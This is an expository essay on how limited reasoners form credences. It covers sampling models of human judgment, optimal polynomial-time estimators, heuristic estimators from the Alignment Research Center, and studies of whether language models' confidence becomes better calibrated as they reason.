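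Icard treats deciding when to stop thinking as part of thinking. In his example, a driver is choosing between two highways and starts with a credence of 0.5 that the first is better. At each point she can act on her present credence or take another draw. Once she has drawn, her credence is the proportion of draws that favour the first highway. If she is already approaching the fork at high speed, a draw would take too long, and she should act without thinking. In his simulations, an agent that set the number of draws using a rough estimate of the stakes and of the time or effort involved did better than any agent that always drew the same number. Icard avoids the regress of deciding how much to think by allowing that the choice between thinking and acting can be a simple reflex.

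### Do people choose by sampling?

The average of many people's answers often agrees closely with a Bayesian model, even though individuals' answers usually don't. Noah Goodman and colleagues (2008) reanalysed an experiment in which more than 100 participants learned to sort objects into two categories, then classified seven test objects. For each object, the proportion of participants who chose a category was close to the probability given by averaging over all possible sorting rules. But each person's seven answers were consistent with picking just one or two rules and applying them throughout. Participants seemed to pick each rule about as often as its posterior probability would suggest.

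Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum (2006) found the same pattern in predictions about everyday life. They asked, for example, how long a cake would bake in total if it had already been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median answers were close to the best predictions from real baking times, and the spread of answers resembled the spread of the posterior distribution. If everyone had calculated the best prediction and reported it with small errors, the answers would have clustered around it.

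Mozer, Pashler and Homaei pointed out that a crowd can produce such averages even if each member knows very little. One person may remember two cakes and another may remember two different ones. Each could then give the same answer every time, without drawing random samples in her head. To tell the two explanations apart, experimenters have to question the same person more than once.

Edward Vul and Harold Pashler (2008) had people guess twice at questions such as what percentage of the United Nations' members are African countries. Icard reports that the average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than the guesses were on average. The benefit was larger when people made the guesses three weeks apart than when they made both on the same day. If a person's errors have variance v on each occasion and correlation r between occasions, the error of the average has variance v(1 + r)/2.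 For example, averaging reduces the variance by 10% when the correlation is 0.8, and by 30% when it is 0.4. The larger benefit after three weeks therefore suggests that the second guess was more independent of the first.

This is difficult to explain if each person looks up a fixed opinion. It also fits a finding from another laboratory, cited by Vul and colleagues, that people with poorer working memory gave less correlated guesses even without a delay, perhaps because they were less able to reuse their first guess. But independence between guesses isn't evidence that the person's model of the world is right, because an error in the model affects every draw in the same way and doesn't average out. When Vul and colleagues asked people to estimate the price of goods such as diamond rings several times, each person's guesses varied much less than real prices do, while the averages of different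 people varied about as much as real prices. The researchers think reused draws explain much of this, but the price data alone can't rule out that each person had a narrow and mistaken idea of what rings cost.

The sampling account also predicts that people will draw more samples when more is at stake. Vul and colleagues tested this with 25 earlier experiments in which participants repeatedly chose between two options. If one option pays off 70% of the time, a person who follows a single draw will choose it 70% of the time, while one who follows the majority of three will choose it 78% of the time. They therefore estimated the number of draws from how often participants chose the better option. They measured the stakes as the money a participant would gain by always choosing the better option instead of choosing it only as often as it paid off. On logarithmic scales, the correlation between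 the stakes and the estimated number of draws was 0.61, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.28 to 0.81.

This is moderate support, because the experiments differed in many other ways, and people who calculated probabilities exactly but concentrated harder when money was involved would produce a similar correlation. Some choices also look too consistent to come from sampling. Icard considers a die with five red sides and one green. Almost nobody would bet on green for a single roll, but a person who followed one imagined roll would bet on green one time in six, and a person who followed the majority of three would still do so about 7% of the time. He concludes that people sometimes override sampling or don't use it at all, and that nobody can yet say precisely when.

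### Anchoring as a chain stopped early

Independent draws often take too much computation, so computers usually make each draw by changing the last one slightly. The Boltzmann machine does this by updating one object at a time and leaving the other four alone. Such a sequence is called a Markov chain, and its early states resemble the starting point. Suppose the machine starts with a room that has only a stove and a sink, and the first object it updates is the chair. The weights add up to −2.2, so the machine adds a chair with probability 0.10, although about 65% of the rooms it draws have a chair in the long run.

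Dependence between draws makes each one less informative, even after the chain's starting point no longer affects them. If the correlation between successive draws is 0.9 and is multiplied by 0.9 with each further step, a long chain needs about 19 times as many draws as an independent sample to reach the same accuracy.

Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012) used chains to explain anchoring, the tendency of estimates to stay close to a number that people have just considered. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, participants watched a wheel of fortune spin, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then estimated the percentage. Their median estimate was 25 when the wheel showed 10, and 45 when it showed 65.

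In a simple version of the explanation, a person starts at the anchor, and each step of thought removes a tenth of the remaining distance to the average of her own model, apart from random variation. After t steps, her estimate is on average

m + 0.9^t × (a − m),

where a is the anchor and m is the average she would reach with unlimited time. The two medians fit this formula if m is about 34 and she takes about ten steps, which leaves roughly 36% of the original distance. This is only an illustration, because any two medians between the anchors, with the lower one at the lower anchor, would fit some choice of m and t.

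The bias shrinks quickly at first and then more slowly, while each step takes the same amount of time, so at some point the added accuracy no longer justifies another step. Suppose each percentage point of bias costs one cent and each step costs half a cent. A step removes a tenth of the remaining bias, so it is worth taking while the bias is more than 5 points. If a step cost one cent, she should stop when the bias reached 10 points. If instead each point of bias cost two cents, she should continue until it reached 2.5 points. A real person doesn't know the remaining bias and has to rely on what is typical for such questions. Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman found that reasonably accurate decisions are possible long before a chain has settled down, so the best strategy for a mind with limited time may leave its estimates biased towards the starting value. They also compared the model's quantitative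 predictions with published anchoring data and concluded that anchoring is consistent with approximate Bayesian inference.

Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) tested these predictions in two experiments that varied the penalties for taking time and for making errors. People adjusted their estimates less when the time penalty was higher and more when the error penalty was higher, whether the experimenters supplied the anchor or participants came up with it themselves. The results are evidence against the idea that people stay near the anchor regardless of incentives. But people would also behave this way if they adjusted in deliberate, orderly steps and stopped sooner under time pressure, so the results are better evidence for early stopping than for random sampling.

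Averaging many people's answers removes most of the error that comes from small independent samples, because those errors lean in no particular direction. It doesn't remove the bias from anchoring when everyone starts from the same number on a wheel.

### The Bayesian sampler

One draw is of little use to a person who is asked how likely something is rather than what to choose. Her tally would be 0 or 1, and if she treated it as her credence, she should be willing to bet everything she owns on it. Even with three draws, her only possible answers are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Vul and colleagues accept that people seem to use more draws for these graded judgments than for choices.

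Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, proposed another solution. They suggest that people correct a small tally with a prior, which makes it less extreme. The prior is generic, meaning that it is the same for every question. If S of N draws have the outcome, the reported credence is

(S + β) / (N + 2β),

where β is a positive number that sets the strength of the correction. The formula treats the person as if she had already seen β draws with the outcome and β without it. If β is 1 and N is 3, the four possible answers become 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.

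The correction makes credences more accurate on average. If the probability p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the mean squared error of a plain tally is 1/(6N), and that of the corrected credence with β = 1 is 1/(6(N + 2)). The prior therefore reduces the error as much as two extra draws would. With three draws, it reduces the error from 0.056 to 0.033, and with a hundred it makes almost no difference.

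The gain is uneven, because the correction pulls every answer towards one half. After three draws, someone whose generator produces an outcome 95% of the time will report 0.77 on average, and she will report 0.23 on average for an outcome it produces 5% of the time. For probabilities this extreme, she would be more accurate on average without the correction.

It also makes her credences incoherent. Suppose the doctor imagines three patients to judge her three rival diagnoses. Whichever patients she imagines, the proportions with each diagnosis add up to 1. But she adds β to each tally as if each diagnosis were a separate yes-or-no question, so with β equal to 1 her three credences add up to 6/5. Her credences in a single diagnosis and its negation still add up to 1. She could avoid the incoherence by using a prior designed for three possibilities, but then she would have to know how many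 possibilities there were before she could judge any of them.

The same correction can produce a conjunction fallacy that persists when we average over many people. In Icard's machine, 30% of rooms have a stove and 17% have both a stove and a sink. If a person makes five draws to judge whether a room has a stove, her average credence with β equal to 1 is (5 × 0.30 + 1)/7, or 0.36. If she makes only one draw for the combination because it is harder to imagine, her average credence is (0.17 + 1)/3, or 0.39, which is higher because she has thought about the combination less.

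A rival explanation of the same biases is that people report plain tallies but sometimes miscount. If they misread each draw with probability d, their average report is (1 − 2d)p + d. This equals the Bayesian sampler's average when d is β/(N + 2β), so we can't use average judgments of single events to tell which explanation is right. Individual answers might help, because a person who miscounts can still arrive at 0 or 1, while the correction never produces either value. But a person who arrives at 0.97 may round it up to 1, so a report of 1 doesn't rule out the correction.

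### Is a propensity to sample a belief?

Critics can accept that people sample and still deny that a propensity to produce certain samples is a degree of belief. A person can't observe her own sampling propensities or control them directly, so it may seem odd to call them her beliefs. Icard replies that the standard definitions of degree of belief have the same feature, since she may also be surprised by the probabilities we work out from her preferences among bets. A sampling propensity can meet his requirements for a subjective probability, which are that it represents how things look from her point of view, responds to evidence, and combines with her desires to guide her actions.

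Not everything that comes to mind meets these conditions. Icard imagines a hiker who sees a snake and, by some quirk, keeps picturing it reciting Shakespeare's sonnets. She doesn't act as if the snake could speak, so we shouldn't count the picture towards her credence. This helps in his example, but it means that observers have to find out which of her imaginings affect her choices before they can work out her credences. That brings the definition closer to Ramsey's.

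The hiker also raises a harder problem, because she may know that few snakes in the area are dangerous and still think of a bite at once. Falk Lieder and colleagues (2014) proposed that the mind deliberately oversamples extreme outcomes. They estimated that a driver tempted to send a text message would need 700 million ordinary draws for an even chance of imagining a disaster, but that a single draw weighted by importance would almost certainly produce one. If credence is the propensity to sample an outcome, the driver appears to be almost certain of a crash. Icard is inclined to accept a version of this conclusion, because the hiker's fright shows that some part of her mind treats the danger as probable, whatever she would say on reflection.

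That answer works only if she uses the draws uncorrected. Suppose a player of Russian roulette imagines the bullet in half of her draws, although its probability is 1/6. She can correct for this by weighting each draw with a bullet by 1/3 and each draw without one by 5/3. Her weighted tally then averages 1/6, and this average guides her choice. By Icard's own conditions, her credence should be 1/6, not her propensity of 1/2.

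Another objection is that this view seems to remove the question of whether degrees of belief ought to obey the probability axioms, since propensities obey them automatically. Icard thinks the question becomes how well a person uses her generator. The person who overestimates how common "ing" words are uses hers badly, by making two separate searches where one would do, even though her propensities obey the axioms. We can still ask which model she should draw from, how many draws she should make, and how much bias she should tolerate to save time.

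Icard doesn't claim that all credences are tallies of samples. He thinks it very likely that P and NP, two classes of computational problems, are different, but he bases this on expert opinion and mathematical evidence, not on being able to imagine more situations in which they differ. Savage's example of a remote digit of pi shows why sampling is of little use for such questions. A person could imagine digits from 0 to 9 at random, and the share of 3s would settle near one tenth. A million more draws would only bring it closer to one tenth, because her way of generating digits contains no information about which one is correct.

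## Best estimates within a computation limit

Suppose Savage's bettor gives a credence of 1/2 to a remote digit of pi being 3, and 1/18 to each of the other nine digits. If the digit is 3, her total squared error is 0.28, while someone who gives 1/10 to every digit has an error of 0.90. She has still chosen badly, because she knows nothing that favours 3. If each keeps these credences for many remote digits, about one digit in ten will be a 3, so her error will average about 1.08, while the other person's will stay at 0.90.

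Several proposals define the right credence for a reasoner with limited time by comparing procedures for assigning credences. They score each procedure over a whole class of questions and compare it only with others that have a similar limit on computation. A procedure is best if none of these others scores noticeably better.

### Optimal polynomial-time estimators

Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, imagines a bet on a car's number plate. A friend claims that 7,614,829 is composite and offers to pay ten times the stake if it is prime. The prime number theorem, with quick checks for divisibility by 2, 3 and 5, gives a credence of about 22% that it is prime. The bet is worth taking at any credence above 1 in 11. The number is composite (271 × 28,099), so the bet loses, but one loss doesn't show that the 22% estimate was wrong.

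Kosoy's definition therefore applies to a yes-or-no question about many strings of symbols, together with a probability distribution over the strings of each size k. For number plates, the question might be whether a number is prime, with every k-digit number equally likely. An estimator P is a program that reads a string x and returns a number P(x). It must run in polynomial time, the same standard of speed as for belief networks, with k as the size of the problem. Let f(x) be 1 if the true answer is yes and 0 if it is no. P is optimal if, for every rival Q that also runs in polynomial time,

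average of (P(x) − f(x))² ≤ average of (Q(x) − f(x))² + ε(k).

Each average is an expected Brier score, and ε(k) is an allowance that shrinks to 0 as k grows. In the strictest version, ε(k) must shrink faster than 1/k, 1/k² and every other power of 1/k.

Now suppose a critic offers a correction S, an efficient program with outputs between −1 and 1, and replaces P with P + tS for some number t. Let c be the average of (f − P) × S, which measures how well the correction tracks P's errors. The average squared error changes by

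−2tc + t² × (average of S²).

Setting t equal to c reduces the error by at least c². If P is optimal, the error can fall by at most ε, so c can't be larger than the square root of ε. Conversely, any rival Q is P plus the correction Q − P, so if no efficient correction tracks P's errors, no efficient rival scores noticeably better. Kosoy proves precise versions of both results.

Suppose a reasoner searching for primes near a million gives every number a credence of 0.072 of being prime. She can correct her credences using an S equal to 1 for odd numbers and −1 for even ones. Here c is 0.072, so her credence rises to 0.144 for odd numbers and falls to 0 for even ones, as it would if she checked each number for divisibility by 2. The correction lowers her average Brier score by 0.072², or about 0.005.

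Calibration follows from the same condition. Let S be 1 when P(x) is between 0.6 and 0.7, and 0 otherwise. If the answer were yes for fewer than 60% of the questions in that range, S would be correlated with the error, which the condition rules out. So an optimal estimator is well calibrated in any range that contains a large enough share of the questions. Kosoy also proves counterparts of the addition rule and of the ratio formula for conditional credence, provided that the event conditioned on isn't too rare.

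A polynomial limit allows far more computation than mental arithmetic on a walk. In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found a method that determines whether a number is prime in polynomial time, so the optimal estimator for number plates returns 0 or 1, not 22%. Intermediate credences are optimal only when no efficient method finds the answer. Kosoy's example uses one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Cryptographers believe that such functions exist, though nobody has proved it. For some yes-or-no questions about the input of such a function, no efficient program given only the output does noticeably better than a coin toss, so always answering 1/2 is optimal.

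Kosoy's guarantee holds only in the limit, as the questions get longer. A rival estimator could do much better on every seven-digit plate, as long as its advantage disappeared for longer numbers.

### Existence and uniqueness

Kosoy proves two existence theorems, both using a particular class of allowances ε. The class is broad enough to include any improvement that polynomially more time produces.

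One theorem covers every problem of this kind but allows the estimator to use advice, a short string that depends on the size of the problem and the time limit but not on the particular question. The advice is the best program within set limits on length and running time, and the estimator runs it. The proof shows that a best program exists but gives no way to find it.

The other theorem gives a way to find such an estimator when people can efficiently generate random questions along with estimates of the answers that are right on average. For a one-way function, they can choose the input and compute the output, so they already know the answer. The estimator generates a batch of these questions, runs every program up to a certain length on them, and picks the program with the lowest total squared error. It needs no advice if the generator needs none. But if it considers programs of up to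 20 bits, it must test about 2.1 million of them, and Kosoy's construction uses 20⁴, or 160,000, questions. That takes more than 300 billion runs before it answers anything, even though only the simplest programs fit in 20 bits.

Optimal estimators are also unique, up to a form of equivalence: any two of them nearly agree on average. Suppose P and P′ are both optimal, and consider the estimator halfway between them. Its average squared error is the mean of theirs minus a quarter of the average of (P − P′)². Since it is also efficient, its error can't be lower than either of theirs by more than ε, so the average of (P − P′)² is at most 4ε. This bounds only the average, so P and P′ can still disagree completely about a single number plate.

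### MacFie on single questions

*Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (MacFie, 2017) reaches a similar definition by asking what counts as a fair bet on an unproved statement. On this account, a single question has no meaningful plausibility apart from its truth value, because the best program for it just prints the right answer. If the remote digit of pi is 3, for example, a program that prints "3" is short, fast and correct. A theory of limited reasoners therefore has to assess a function that assigns plausibilities to many statements.

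MacFie prefers to score a function that makes estimates within a computation limit by its average result over a fixed distribution of questions, and cites Kosoy for the mathematics. Scoring by the worst result doesn't help, because a function that always returns 1/2 has a squared error of 1/4 on every question. Any function with a smaller worst-case error must be on the correct side of 1/2 every time, so rounding its outputs would solve the problem exactly.

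MacFie also describes the problem as a market. A seller posts a price f(x) for an asset that will pay F(x), and a buyer buys g(x) units of it, where a negative g(x) means a sale. The buyer's total gain is the sum of (F(x) − f(x)) × g(x). This is Kosoy's c with purchases instead of corrections and a sum instead of an average. However, MacFie's buyer can concentrate on whichever assets the seller has mispriced, which makes the seller much worse off. Suppose each asset pays $1 if a given logical formula has a solution. Citing a result by Dan Gutfreund, Ronen Shaltiel and Amnon Ta-Shma, MacFie notes that unless P equals NP, an efficient buyer can gain more than some fixed amount infinitely often against any efficiently computed prices. This holds even though an optimal estimator that can use advice exists for any fixed distribution of formulas.

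### Outcome indistinguishability

*Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020), by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, proposes a similar test for predictions about the world. Suppose a forecaster gives each day a probability of rain. A critic is any program from a chosen class that receives a day and an outcome, then accepts or rejects the pair. The outcome comes either from the real weather or from a simulation in which it rains with the forecaster's probability. The forecaster passes if each critic's chance of accepting differs between the two cases by at most ε.

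In the earlier weather example, it rains on 40% of days, half of all days have dark clouds, and 30% of days have both. A forecaster who announces 0.4 every day has the overall frequency right. But a critic that accepts only rainy days with dark clouds would accept 30% of real days and only 20% of simulated ones, because in the simulation it rains on 40% of cloudy days. The difference is 0.1, so she fails if ε is smaller than that. She would pass this critic by announcing 0.6 on cloudy days and 0.2 on the others, although a critic that also uses barometer readings might still distinguish her simulated days from real ones.

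If a critic accepts a pair only when the answer is yes and S(x) is 1, the difference between its two acceptance rates is Kosoy's c. Passing all efficient critics of this kind therefore means resisting all efficient corrections whose outputs are 0 or 1. In the no-access version, which *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) examines, critics don't receive the forecast, so in general they can't pick out the days when the forecaster said 0.7 and check her calibration.

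*Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) uses critics that each compute how much greater the loss is under some rule for acting, drawn from a chosen class, than when acting on the forecast. In the simulation the forecasts are the true probabilities, so no rule has a lower expected loss than acting on them. If the expected difference in loss is the same in the real world to within ε, no rule in the class can beat the forecast there by more than ε. With squared error as the loss, this is Kosoy's original condition, except that the forecast is compared with a chosen class of rules instead of all efficient programs.

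### The presumption of independence

These definitions specify what the best guess would achieve but give little practical help in finding it. Mathematicians often guess by treating events as independent and multiplying their probabilities. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, ask whether a general procedure, which they call a heuristic estimator, could make such guesses. It takes a mathematical quantity Y and a set of arguments π, and returns an estimate G(Y | π). It treats quantities as independent by default and revises the estimate when an argument shows a connection. A new argument can therefore overturn an earlier estimate, though it cannot overturn a valid proof.

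The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives an example from number theory. Each number from 1 to 2³⁰ has a value of +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Someone estimating the average value could presume that +1 and −1 are equally common and that different numbers' values are independent, so her estimate starts at 0. If she then checks 100 numbers and finds that all have the value +1, she raises her estimate only to 100/2³⁰, or about one ten-millionth, because she presumes that the values she checked are unrelated to the rest. Someone who treated the 100 numbers as a random sample would estimate an average of 1.

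### The last divisions of 999,983

The reasoner who had divided 999,983 by 2, 3, 5 and 7 had a credence of 0.317 that it was prime. Suppose she continues through all 168 primes below 1,000, and none of them divides it. If she presumes that the divisions are independent, the proportion of numbers that survive them all is

1/2 × 2/3 × 4/5 × 6/7 × ... × 996/997 = 0.081.

The proportion of primes among numbers near a million is about 0.072, so her credence that 999,983 is prime is 0.072/0.081, or 0.89. But her divisions have already proved that it is prime. If it were the product of two smaller numbers, one of them would be below 1,000, because two factors of at least 1,000 multiply to at least a million. That factor would have a prime divisor that she had already tried. So every number just below a million that survives the divisions is prime, and the true proportion of survivors is about 0.072,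 not 0.081.

The error comes from the larger divisors. After the 25 primes below 100, the independence calculation gives a credence of 0.60, which is close to the true proportion of primes among the survivors. Each of the other 143 primes p divides about 1/p of those survivors, and these proportions total about 0.40. But none of the survivors near 999,983 is divisible by two of these primes. The product of two of them is at most 988,027, so such a survivor would need a third factor above 100, and the product of all three would exceed a million.

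Since no number fails two of the 143 tests, about 40% of the survivors fail one and 60% pass them all. Under the independence calculation, some numbers fail two or more tests, so the same total number of failures is spread over only 33% of the survivors, and 67% pass every test. When a number passes every test, her credence should rise from 0.60 to 0.60/0.60, or 1, but the independence calculation raises it only to 0.60/0.67, or 0.89.

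Using larger numbers and more divisions wouldn't close the gap. A theorem that Franz Mertens proved in 1874 implies that the independence calculation overestimates the survivors by about 12% for all large numbers, so the final credence stays near 0.89. To close the gap, she needs the argument about factors, which shows that the tests are connected. A composite number near 999,983 that survives any 167 of them must fail the remaining one. By Kosoy's standard, she could easily have corrected her 0.89 by reporting 1 whenever no division finds a factor. The correction would lower her average Brier score by less than 0.001, because she reports 0.89 for only about 7% of numbers.

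### Requirements for heuristic estimators

Two requirements for heuristic estimators are linearity and respect for proofs. Linearity means that the estimate of a sum is the sum of the estimates. Respect for proofs means that if the arguments include a proof that Y is at least 5, the estimate of Y must be at least 5. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. In the simplest case, if G(Y | π) is the estimate of Y given arguments π, then the estimate of Y − G(Y | π) given π should be 0.

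These requirements can pull against each other. Suppose A, B and C each take the value +1 or −1 on every input, and separate arguments suggest that the products AB, BC and CA each average −0.6. By linearity, the estimated average of (A + B + C)² is

3 + 2 × (−0.6 − 0.6 − 0.6) = −0.6.

But a square can't be negative. If someone supplies the one-line proof of this, the estimator has to change at least one of the three estimates, even though the argument for each concerned only its own pair. We might want the estimator to avoid such combinations without waiting for a proof, but this conflicts with the limit on computation, because deciding whether a long list of these averages could all be true together is NP-hard, like exact inference in belief networks.

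Another conflict is between learning from examples and resisting bad arguments. Christiano and colleagues' main open problem is to find an estimator that accepts sound uses of the presumption of independence but rejects spurious ones. Someone who wants a high estimate of the average sign could show the estimator only numbers whose sign is +1. If the estimator presumes independence, 100 such examples move the estimate by only one ten-millionth, but 100 examples chosen without bias move it no further. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) replies that if a function always returned 1, there would be a short explanation of why, and the estimator should not conclude this until it has that explanation.

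### Estimators against random sampling

Since 2025, the Alignment Research Center has judged its estimators by comparing them with random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. Its motivation is AI safety, where a catastrophic failure may be too rare for random tests to reveal. For example, suppose a failure requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Estimating the probability of failure directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples. Someone who knows that the conditions are independent can instead estimate each probability separately, with about three million samples in total, and multiply the results.

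The Alignment Research Center conjectures that an estimator with a suitable explanation of a program can always match sampling. It calls this the matching sampling principle. The first version of the conjecture had MacFie's problem with single questions, because the explanation could simply state the answer. The organisation fixed this by requiring one short explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the same program. In 2025 it reported estimators that compete with sampling for several random problems, such as the probability that a random point satisfies a list of randomly chosen linear inequalities.

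Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed results, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They study simple neural networks that pass a list of numbers through several layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers in the layer before it and replaces negative sums with 0. They choose the weights at random, then estimate each network's average output over normally distributed inputs. Their estimator starts with the known distribution of the inputs and approximates the distribution at each layer from the one before, until it reaches the output. It does this without ever running the network, whereas sampling runs the network on many inputs and averages the results.

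A setting called K controls how much detail the method keeps. At K = 1 it keeps mainly the averages, at K = 2 it also tracks how pairs of numbers vary together, and at higher settings it includes larger groups. It treats most of the relations it leaves out as absent, so it assumes less independence as K rises.

In networks with 256 numbers in each layer and two hidden layers (the layers between input and output), the best versions had about 1,000 times less squared error than sampling with the same number of arithmetic operations. With four hidden layers, they had 10 to 100 times less. With eight, the estimator did worse than sampling once K reached 4. Wu and colleagues prove that, for any fixed depth, a version of their method beats sampling in wide enough networks, assuming that polynomials replace the step that removes negative sums. In narrow networks, raising K can make the estimate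 worse, so taking more connections into account doesn't always help. In bounded conditioning, by contrast, further calculation never widens the range.

The estimator's advantage was greater for rare events. The researchers changed the last layer so that the average became a small probability, and gave the estimator about as much computation as 5,695 samples require. When the probability is below 1 in 5,695, a sampler with that much computation does worse than always guessing 0. The estimator's typical error was under 30% of the true value even for probabilities 100 times smaller, about 1 in 570,000.

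These comparisons count arithmetic operations, not time. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the method often takes longer to run than sampling because nobody has seriously optimized it for real hardware. The method also relies on the weights being random. Training can create important relations among many numbers at once, and the current method leaves most of these out.

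An open contest now focuses on the weakness in deep networks. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* reports that the organisers' methods break down as depth grows, and it allows contestants to use any method, including sampling. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* specifies networks 1,024 numbers wide and 16 layers deep, with submissions open until 17 October 2026. A sampler could run each network about 65,000 times within the budget of 2⁴¹ operations.

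### Who chooses the questions and arguments?

All these standards depend on choices that they don't determine, such as which distribution to use. Before any trial division, the credence that 999,983 is prime is 0.072 if we treat it as a random number near a million and 0.145 if we treat it as a random odd number near a million. It might be 0.95 if we treat it as a number that writers use to illustrate primes. Kosoy's result that optimal estimators nearly agree applies only after someone has chosen the distribution.

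MacFie accepts that some of this subjectivity may be unavoidable, but replies that we can still assess general methods, because people tend to use the same heuristics across many problems. This is a good reply for trial division, which the reasoner could use on thousands of numbers, but it is weaker for famous conjectures. Kurt Gödel's example was the claim that, for every n, there is a nonzero digit between the n-th and n²-th digits of pi. Even if we place this claim in a standard class of problems, a program can contain its truth value as a special case, and we can't tell from the class which value that is.

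Heuristic estimators don't need a distribution of questions, but their results depend on which arguments people give them. The Alignment Research Center replies that when a presumption of independence fails, some further argument will explain the failure and correct the estimate. The case of 999,983 fits this well, since one sentence about factors raises the credence from 0.89 to 1. The general claim is hard to test, because when nobody has found such an argument, a defender can always say that it exists and that people should keep looking.

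A related conjecture, which Wu and colleagues call bold, is that deductive estimators can match any method of estimation if they are given an account of how training or some other process selected the program's parameters. If so, we could, for example, estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about the rules and the programs' strategies, without playing a game. According to the Alignment Research Center's essay, the organisation has no clear definition of the deductive, or "mechanistic", methods it is looking for. It also doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to identify a program's structure and give it to an estimator, and continued failure to find one would, according to the essay, be "a huge red flag".

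## Language models' confidence before and after reasoning

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, in which they try approaches, check them and sometimes go back. The number of reasoning tokens is a budget for computation, and if the question and the model stay the same, any change in the model's confidence comes from that computation. But unlike in bounded conditioning, no formula links the chain of thought to the confidence, so experiments are needed to find out whether longer reasoning makes the confidence more accurate.

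### How researchers measure a model's confidence

For each token it generates, a model computes a probability for every token that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can treat the probability of the token "B" as the model's credence in answer B. However, this number is only the probability that "B" comes next, so after a chain of thought that ends "so the answer must be B", it will be close to 1 however weak the argument was. On open questions, a model also splits its probability between different wordings of the same answer. Companies often don't release these probabilities.

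Researchers can instead ask the model to state its confidence as a number, which works with any model and adds only a few tokens. But that number is also generated text, and Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) warn in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* that it may reflect the wording of the prompt or the fluency of the reasoning before it.

Another method is to ask the model the same question many times and use the share of attempts that give a particular answer as its confidence in that answer. This share measures how reliably the model arrives at the answer, so a model that makes the same mistake every time gets a confidence of 1. The method also takes more computation, since ten attempts take ten times as much as one.

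A second model can read the chain of thought and estimate after each step how likely the answer is to be right. This works even for reasoning that contains no statement of confidence. The estimates measure how confident the text would make a reader, which may differ from the confidence the first model would report.

### Accuracy and calibration

Reasoning can help a model find more right answers, and it can make the model's confidence more useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score improves in both cases, so researchers use two further measures. To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), they group answers by confidence and average the gaps between each group's average confidence and its accuracy, weighting each gap by group size. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting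 as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

The table compares three imaginary models.

| Stated confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 on every question | 60% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 on half the questions and 0.3 on the rest, correct that often in each half | 60% | 0 | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| 0.8 on every question | 80% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.16 |

The second and third models have similar Brier scores for different reasons. The second answers no more questions correctly than the first, but its confidence distinguishes its correct answers from its wrong ones. The third model's confidence doesn't do this, but it answers more questions correctly.

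### Reasoning models and ordinary models

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six reasoning models with ordinary models built from the same base models. The models answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets and placed their confidence in one of ten ranges, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning model had a better ECE, Brier score and AUROC. The published figures for QwQ and Qwen3, two of the reasoning models, are identical in every column. This looks like a copying error, so six of the comparisons are in doubt.

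The gains didn't depend on higher accuracy. On one set of factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 answered 57% correctly, versus 64% for its non-reasoning counterpart. But its confidence matched its accuracy more closely (ECE 0.209 versus 0.246) and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.721 versus 0.643).

Yoon and colleagues tracked confidence during reasoning by cutting each chain of thought after 0%, 10%, 20% and so on of its tokens and making the model answer immediately. In one example, the model correctly answered Cleisthenes, the Athenian reformer, at every cut. Its confidence rose when it mentioned his council of 500, fell when it considered Pericles, and rose again when it rejected Pericles. Across two sets of factual questions, the reasoning models' confidence generally became better calibrated as the chain went on, while accuracy changed little. The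 ordinary models showed no steady improvement, and on one set their Brier scores were best with no reasoning.

The researchers also edited one model's chains of thought to remove alternatives and backtracking, leaving only steps that supported the final answer. On one set of questions, the model's ECE rose from 0.042 to 0.161, close to the 0.150 it had with no reasoning, while its accuracy stayed at about 73%. Removing only the passage in which the model assessed its own confidence raised the ECE to just 0.063. Considering other answers seems to matter much more for calibration than reflecting on confidence directly. Adding "Wait" to the end of a chain to make the models continue didn't reliably improve calibration.

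### Calibration at different budgets

Hiremath and Hiremath tested a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on 47 questions designed to mislead it. They told the model to answer directly, to reason briefly, to work step by step, or to explore several approaches and check its work. They describe these four conditions as reasoning budgets of about 0, 128, 512 and 2,048 tokens, but they set the budgets only through the wording of the prompt.

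| Approximate budget in tokens | Accuracy | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.1% | 0.044 |
| 128 | 73.2% | 0.104 |
| 512 | 65.3% | 0.050 |
| 2,048 | 73.9% | 0.015 |

They conclude that brief reasoning gave the worst calibration. But they also report that average confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.493 with no reasoning and by 0.245 at the largest budget. Expected calibration error (ECE) can't be smaller than this overall gap, because it averages the size of the gap in each group of answers, so overconfidence in one group can't cancel underconfidence in another. The reported ECE figures and overall gaps therefore can't both be right for the same answers.

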